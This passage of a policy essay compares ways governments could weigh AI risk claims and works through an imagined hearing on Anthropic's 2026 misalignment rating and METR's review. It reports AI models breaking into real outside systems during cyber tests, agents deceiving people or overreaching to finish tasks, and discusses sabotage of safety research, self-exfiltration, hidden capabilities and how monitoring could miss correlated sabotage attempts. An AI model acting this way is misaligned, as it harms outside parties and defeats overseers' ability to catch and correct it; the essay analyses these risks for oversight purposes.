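Both answers seem right, for different claims. The objection is weak against a hearing on long-range forecasts but strong against one that treats every fact as equally open to dispute. The organisers could refuse to hear a dispute over a fact unless the side denying it first produced some evidence. The judges should also be free to write that one side had no case, which is a good reason to keep judges. But the organisers shouldn't reject a hearing just because one side calls the other a fringe, since each camp on AI risk has sometimes said that about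 the other.

### Reports, panels and a conference

Governments have other ways to hear about AI risk. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes producing evidence, gathering it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He thinks the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, is the best available attempt at gathering the evidence. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. The 2025 edition had 96 expert contributors, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report records existing agreement but isn't designed to create it.

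The United Nations has a newer body with a similar task, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. It is supposed to produce a yearly summary that informs policy without recommending any, a separation Kantrowitz also favored. The panel's weakness is political, since the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the appointments. Even before the vote, Bommasani thought the panel might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks to the UN in September 2025.

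Bommasani believes nobody is doing the third job. He wants NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to take it on by learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than voting. If they can't, the report can set out alternative interpretations and attach dissenters' comments. The authors express uncertainty in standard phrases tied to probabilities, so "likely" means at least a two-thirds chance.

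Those phrases would work badly for AI risk. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers anything from 0% to 33%. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both could sign a statement calling it unlikely, and a minister reading that statement would not know that they disagreed.

A second problem with NeurIPS is that its attendees may lack the relevant expertise. Bommasani wants the process to be legitimate, meaning that the participants are experts and that scientists can join easily. But Field's questionnaire went mostly to people who had published at NeurIPS, and most of those who replied barely knew the safety literature. A consensus among people who attend the biggest AI conference would be good evidence about how to train models, but perhaps not about whether they might escape control. Bommasani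 admits that the conference also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

He also suggests that rival consensus projects could do harm, because the aim is a single collective view. Commoner would have had more reason to worry about that than about the science court.

| Format | What happens to disagreement | Who has to answer questions | Speed | Source of authority |
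|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Authors describe the competing views | Authors deal with reviewers' comments, but not in public | Yearly, with shorter updates | Support from many governments |
| UN panel | Members summarise the science for all countries | The chairs report to governments at the UN | Yearly | The General Assembly, over American opposition |
| NeurIPS consensus (proposed) | Researchers look for agreement and record dissent | Researchers question one another | Unknown; the IPCC takes about five years per report | The conference's reputation |
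| Forecasting panel | The organisers publish the spread of estimates | Usually nobody, in public | Weeks | The forecasters' past accuracy |
| Adversarial hearing | Opponents test each other's claims, then judges write a finding | Named experts | Months to years | Whoever commissions it, and the trust it earns |

Forecasting panels are the fastest of these methods and the only one that routinely produces numerical estimates. But their record is mostly on short-term questions, and in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on those questions had little relation to how worried they were about extinction. Hearings are slow for how much they cover. The national breast implant panel took three years on a question much narrower than AI risk, and a finding that took that long could easily describe an AI model that nobody uses any more.

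The advantage of a hearing is that a named person has to answer an opponent's follow-up question. The other ways of advising governments don't reliably require this. In Bengio's report, for example, a reviewer's sharp comment may lead to a softened sentence, and the reader never learns that there was an argument.

None of these formats necessarily produces new evidence. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, compares AI with early cars. For decades, people learned which cars were dangerous mostly from accident reports that didn't explain why the crashes had happened. Then insurers paid for crash tests, and regulators could turn the results into safety rules. Frazier, who also wants specialised juries for AI lawsuits, proposes an international body modelled on the IPCC, because it would cost less than a shared laboratory and suit a field whose researchers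 are scattered around the world.

His own example supports the opposite conclusion. The IPCC reviews other people's research, whereas cars became safer because a small group of engineers ran crash tests. AI companies hold most of the data and computing power needed for comparable tests. An expert panel can object to that in its next report, but a hearing with legal powers could order a company to hand over the results it already has. Someone else would still have to run any tests the company had not done.

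### One disagreement, handled two ways

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report traces the disagreement over how likely people are to lose control of AI to different expectations about future systems' abilities, behaviour and permissions, but it doesn't rule on the likelihood itself. The analysis is careful, and it is useful because a minister who reads it learns that two experts with the same low estimate may have different reasons for it. One may think the abilities are decades away, while the other may trust companies to limit what their systems can do.

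But the minister can't ask either of them anything. A sentence saying that experts disagree is true whether they split evenly or 19 to 1. It also stays true if one side's best argument has been refuted since the previous edition, as long as its supporters haven't changed their minds.

At a hearing, the expert who trusts companies to limit permissions would have to say which permissions she means. An opponent could then ask whether any company already lets its AI systems run code, spend money or change their own monitoring without a person's approval. Company records could show this. If several companies did, she might still think loss of control unlikely, but she would need another reason.

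The hearing would also have disadvantages. It might spend a week on this one expectation, while the report covers many other risks in a single volume. An expert who thinks the abilities will arrive soon but that developers will manage them well doesn't fit neatly on either side, and might never be called. People also tend to hold their views more stubbornly when attacked in public, so a witness who has spent two days defending a view on camera may find it much harder to change her mind than a contributor to the report, who can do so quietly between editions.

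A government could get some of the benefits of both a hearing and a report by letting the team that writes the report choose the question for the hearing. That team knows better than most ministers which disagreement matters most to an upcoming decision. The next edition of the report could then include what the witnesses conceded, and might describe the disagreement among experts a little more specifically.

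## A hearing on one AI risk claim, worked through

Suppose a government adopted that plan, and the team behind the International AI Safety Report chose a claim that an AI company had made about its own models. The hearing below is imaginary, but the documents and incidents in it are real.

### The claim and the review

The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals (misalignment) as low. Its previous rating, in February, was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

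The report is 186 pages long, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic considered two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide flaws in code for a later model to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic dealt separately with misalignment that people have already seen, hidden misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations. In each case the expected harm is roughly:

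chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nobody stopped it × chance that nobody stops it

The result can be low even if one factor is high. Familiar kinds of misalignment certainly exist, but Anthropic thinks they would do little harm and that staff would probably catch them.

Much of the argument depends on the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that's right, the fact that nobody has found sabotage is good evidence that there wasn't any, but several of the low factors become doubtful at once if the premise is wrong.

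In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

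METR had reached a similar verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Two organisations can agree that the risk is low for different reasons, and it matters a great deal which reason is right. If training and monitoring keep the risk low, they may also do so for the next model, but if the models just aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance ends when they improve.

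### Drafting the statements

The referee should ask whether Anthropic's evidence would have revealed a much higher risk if there had been one, rather than whether the risk was low, because both sides would say yes to that.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, might think even this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that the field mostly needs more evidence, not more auditing. That is a good objection to a hearing on the word "low". But a referee's job is mostly to make claims precise, and everyone could see from a list of disputed statements which evidence to produce first.

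Some of the evidence is already public. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported on a test that required Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). On the reassuring side, METR (2026) reported in June that it knew of no AI agents taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, though it also reported that agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish hard tasks.

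Judging by what Anthropic and METR have published, the list of statements might look like this:

| | Statement | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. | Both accept it |
| 2 | By June 2026, METR knew of no AI agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. | Both accept it |
| 3 | On 15 July, neither model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes. | Both accept it as a best guess |
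| 4 | If either model had repeatedly tried to sabotage Anthropic's work, the company's monitoring would probably have caught it. | Disputed |
| 5 | Anthropic's tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, even in a model that suspected it was being tested. | Disputed |
| 6 | Safeguards that are good enough for these models will be good enough for much more capable ones. | Nobody can answer it yet |

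Statement 3 exposes a weakness in the 1976 procedure. METR's conclusion depends mainly on it, and Anthropic's argument relies on it in places, yet it would never reach the judges, because only challenged statements do. Opponents can agree on a statement that is false, and Statement 3 may not be true of all eight routes, since holding back slightly on safety research takes much less ability than escaping from a company's computers. The judges should therefore be able to reopen an accepted statement if a lot depends on it.

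### Choosing the judges

Statements 4 and 5 are about whether somebody would have noticed something, a problem several fields outside AI have long experience with. A statistician who works on rare side effects of medicines would be a natural first choice, because they know how little it can mean when a study finds none. A computer security specialist who has investigated sabotage by employees would know how people with legitimate access avoid monitoring. An experimental psychologist would know how subjects behave when they suspect a test.

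None of the three would know much about how companies train language models. They would need a technical adviser who explains the subject, answers questions from both sides and has no vote. The adviser could still sway them, but everyone would hear the advice.

These judges have no special authority to say how much risk is acceptable, so a lay panel of perhaps 24 randomly chosen people would decide that after the judges had reported. The panel wouldn't rule on statements 4 and 5, because mock jurors have often failed to notice a missing control group, and the dispute over monitoring is largely about a missing comparison. Its members could still question the judges and both sides' experts. They would then say whether Anthropic should be free to keep using such models for its own safety research, given what the judges had and hadn't been able to rule out.

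### Questions for Anthropic

METR's advocate could begin with how well Anthropic finds misbehaviour. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, and that staff discovered a fourth incident after collecting them for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and the search found nothing else as serious.

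The advocate could ask, "Have you ever hidden known examples of sabotage among the transcripts to see how many your search finds?" If so, the judges can ask for the results. If not, nobody knows how much the second search could have missed. The advocate could also ask why anyone should rely on Claude to notice what another Claude model has done wrong, since the two may miss the same things. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment too.

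Anthropic's argument on sabotage is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many attempts would happen where the company monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. Suppose a model makes ten attempts in monitored places and the monitor has a 30% chance of catching each. If the chances are independent, all ten go undetected only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But a method that evades the monitor once may evade it every time, and then the chance that all ten go undetected could be as high as 70%. The expert who testified against Sally Clark assumed that cot deaths in the same family were independent. The next question at the hearing would be whether the witness assumed independence between attempts, and on what basis.

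Asking how much of the models' work goes unmonitored would test the second step. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the disclosures in the company's report, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. One instance may not matter much, but the judges would need to know how the company found it.

AISI published its account of the Mythos 5 test on 4 August. Anthropic published its risk rating ten days later without having reviewed the transcripts, and published its own assessment of them on 23 October. The advocate could then ask whether Anthropic would have given the same rating if it had read the transcripts first. Anthropic might say yes, because the model was overzealous about a task it had been given and wasn't seeking power. That would be a reasonable answer, but the company would then have to explain why it had rated the risk before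 reading the transcripts.

An earlier statement might make this line of questioning more uncomfortable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, and later backed away from that account. In its September assessment, the company judged the behaviour misaligned. The judges would want to know what changed the company's mind, though the change itself isn't evidence of bad faith.

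### Questions for METR

Anthropic's advocate can also fairly ask what evidence would have been adequate. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence of safety must be. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think such a number makes sense for AI alignment, which has no comparable record of failures to calculate from. METR's witness could therefore decline to give a number, but should be able to describe a test that would have been enough. If no feasible test would have been, "inadequate" describes the state of the science more than it does Anthropic's report.

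The advocate could also ask how Jurkovic and colleagues know that the examples they saw were typical. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public made them think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But any candid internal report will contain some failures, and a reader can't tell from a handful of them how often the monitoring works.

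The hardest question is why METR trusts its view of the models' capabilities more than it trusts Anthropic's monitoring. METR's best guess depends on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But its own staff warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". A model that was good at hiding things might also hide its abilities. METR might reply that a model would need many different abilities to cause a catastrophe and would struggle to hide them all. That seems plausible, and the judges should ask for the test results behind it.

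Both organisations have some experience with questions like these. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. For a March 2026 review, it answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). A hearing would put the exchange on the record and let Anthropic question METR in return.

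### Putting a number on ignorance

If the judges expressed their conclusion as a single probability, they would hide the dispute, since the two sides might well give the same one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Lohn (2026) suggests using two measures instead, Belief and Plausibility. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1 in 3, because a third of the sides you've seen have one. But you have firm evidence for only one star in six sides, so your Belief is 1/6. The three unseen sides could all have stars too, making four in total, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two measures represents your ignorance.

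An expert can likewise divide 100% into certainty that something is true, certainty that it is false, and ignorance. The probability is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. Take the statement that the risk from Anthropic's models was really high, and give the two sides some invented numbers:

| | Certain it is true | Certain it is false | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
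| Anthropic | 0.9% | 89.1% | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| METR | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50% | 1% | 51% |

Both would say 1% if asked for a probability. But Anthropic would claim to have ruled out most of the ways it could be wrong, while METR would say that nobody has.

Lohn admits that the method still tries to quantify the unknowable, and that different ways of combining experts' estimates can give strange and varied results. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. It falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if they are instead certain to that remaining degree that there won't be one. Nobody should use such a formula to combine two opposing advocates' numbers.

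The most useful part of Lohn's proposal is that officials should ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, as well as how probable the outcome is. The judges could describe the strength of the evidence on each side in words, because percentages would make three people's impressions look like measurements.

### The finding

Suppose the hearing ends in January 2027, and Anthropic turns out never to have measured how much sabotage its monitoring misses. The finding might read:

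> On 15 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 were probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by any of the eight routes Anthropic considered. Both sides accept this. We are less sure about one route, deliberately poor work on safety research, because it would take less skill than the others. We saw little evidence that either model was trying to do serious, lasting harm. The evidence that neither was trying is weaker than Anthropic suggests in its report, because the company does not know how often its monitoring misses sabotage. We cannot say whether the same safeguards would work on more capable models. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by letting outsiders plant examples of sabotage and count how many its monitoring catches, which we think would take about three months. This finding covers only these two models and expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if Anthropic begins using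 a more capable model for its own research or if evidence emerges of a serious incident that we did not consider.

The finding needs the last condition because a company can learn that its safeguards weren't working. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters didn't run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. A February 2026 finding that relied on them would have needed correcting well before any fixed expiry date.

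Somebody independent also has to decide when a model counts as "more capable". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the company alone decides whether its models have crossed such a threshold, it can keep a favourable finding in force. The judges should specify the capability test and the score at which their finding would expire.

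Some members of the lay panel might then accept the risk because the best guess is reassuring, while others might object that nobody had checked the monitoring. They could also agree on a condition for letting Anthropic keep using the models, such as completing the sabotage test by April.

### What would break

The most important evidence may never become public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the October review of its misalignment claim, but it removed nothing.

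The judges should see everything, and the company should have to persuade the referee that each deletion is necessary. The published finding could then state whether the redacted evidence made the judges more or less worried. The public would have to take the judges' word for it, which is a serious drawback here because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside scientists couldn't help choose between them. Cotra argues for publishing evidence partly because outsiders can't otherwise tell a good evaluator from a friendly one.

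Some findings would be dangerous to publish even if the company didn't object. If the judges discovered that the monitoring misses sabotage split among several agents, publishing the details would help anyone trying to evade it, possibly including future models, which learn from public text. Navaie proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure and a procedure for deciding disputes over hazardous information. A hearing could use something similar, giving the details to the company and the government first and publishing them once the company had fixed the problem. But the lay panel would then have to judge the risk from a summary, and a company might be slow to fix a flaw if fixing it led to bad publicity. A publication deadline would help, but the details would sometimes come out before the repair was ready.

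Conflicts of interest affect the advocates as well as the judges. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

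METR was willing to call the report inadequate, which is some evidence against the worry. But the objection still matters for this hearing because METR agrees that the risk was low, so nobody would be arguing that it was high. The organisers could pay a second critic with no ties to the industry to make that case, if there is a serious one. They could also adopt the accountants' rules for the judges and require them to disclose shares, research money and close relationships. That would exclude many of the people who understand the subject best, so the judges would take longer to prepare and depend more on their technical adviser.

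A company can also refuse to attend the hearing. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as an employee, and that Anthropic couldn't veto their reports. This is much more than most companies have offered, but as Gyges points out, Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. If Anthropic declined to appear, the judges would have only the public documents, and nobody could answer the question about planted sabotage.

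The remedy is a law that requires large AI developers to send witnesses and produce documents, with penalties big enough to matter to a company of Anthropic's size. The law would take time to pass, and it would change how companies write risk reports. Anthropic's report lists its limitations, including that the models may be better at hiding things than the company believes. Lawyers preparing for a hearing would be tempted to delete that admission. The duty should also cover developers that publish no risk report, because otherwise the law would punish companies for being candid.

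Speed may be the hardest problem. The October review appeared 97 days after the date it assessed, even though Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI twice as fast as it did last year. If the judges' finding expires when Anthropic adopts a more capable model, that could happen before they sign it.

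A government could appoint the judges in advance and give them eight weeks from the day a company publishes its claim. The judges could also concentrate on methods, since a finding about how to measure what a monitor misses would stay useful for longer than one about Model 2. But eight weeks is too short for the sabotage test, so the judges would have to rely more on what the company had already done. Permanent judges would also get to know the companies' staff, and would look more like the supreme court of science that Commoner and others feared.

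### Why extinction is different

Organisers would struggle from the start with the claim that AI will probably cause human extinction this century. "Probably" means more than 50%, and even the worried group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with a median estimate of 20%, which also covered outcomes other than extinction. Most people who warn about the risk would have to reject the claim, so the organisers would need an advocate with views like Yampolskiy's.

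They could rewrite it as "at least a 10% chance". That would divide the two groups, but the referee would still struggle to produce a list like the one for Anthropic. The accepted statements would mostly be about today's models. The important disputed ones would resemble statement 6. They would concern whether safeguards will work on systems nobody has built, what goals those systems will have, and how governments will behave decades from now. There would be no logs to demand and no employee who had seen the relevant test. The judges could tell Anthropic how to find out what its monitoring misses, but they could not find out what will happen in 2080 by ordering a three-month experiment.

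They could still draw a map of the disagreement, showing which assumptions lead to which estimates. With Lohn's method, the map might show that the two groups in the 2023 collaboration had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, even though their initial estimates were 250-fold apart. The sceptics would get their initial 0.1% if they were also 49.95% certain that there would be no catastrophe. The worried group would get their initial 25% if they were only 0.15% certain of that and attributed the other 99.8% to ignorance. The groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it.

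Nobody asked the participants to divide their estimates like this, so the numbers only illustrate what is possible. If experts at a hearing did divide their estimates this way, a minister would learn whether to look for better evidence of danger or of safety. The two groups probably wouldn't change their estimates much, just as they didn't in 2023.
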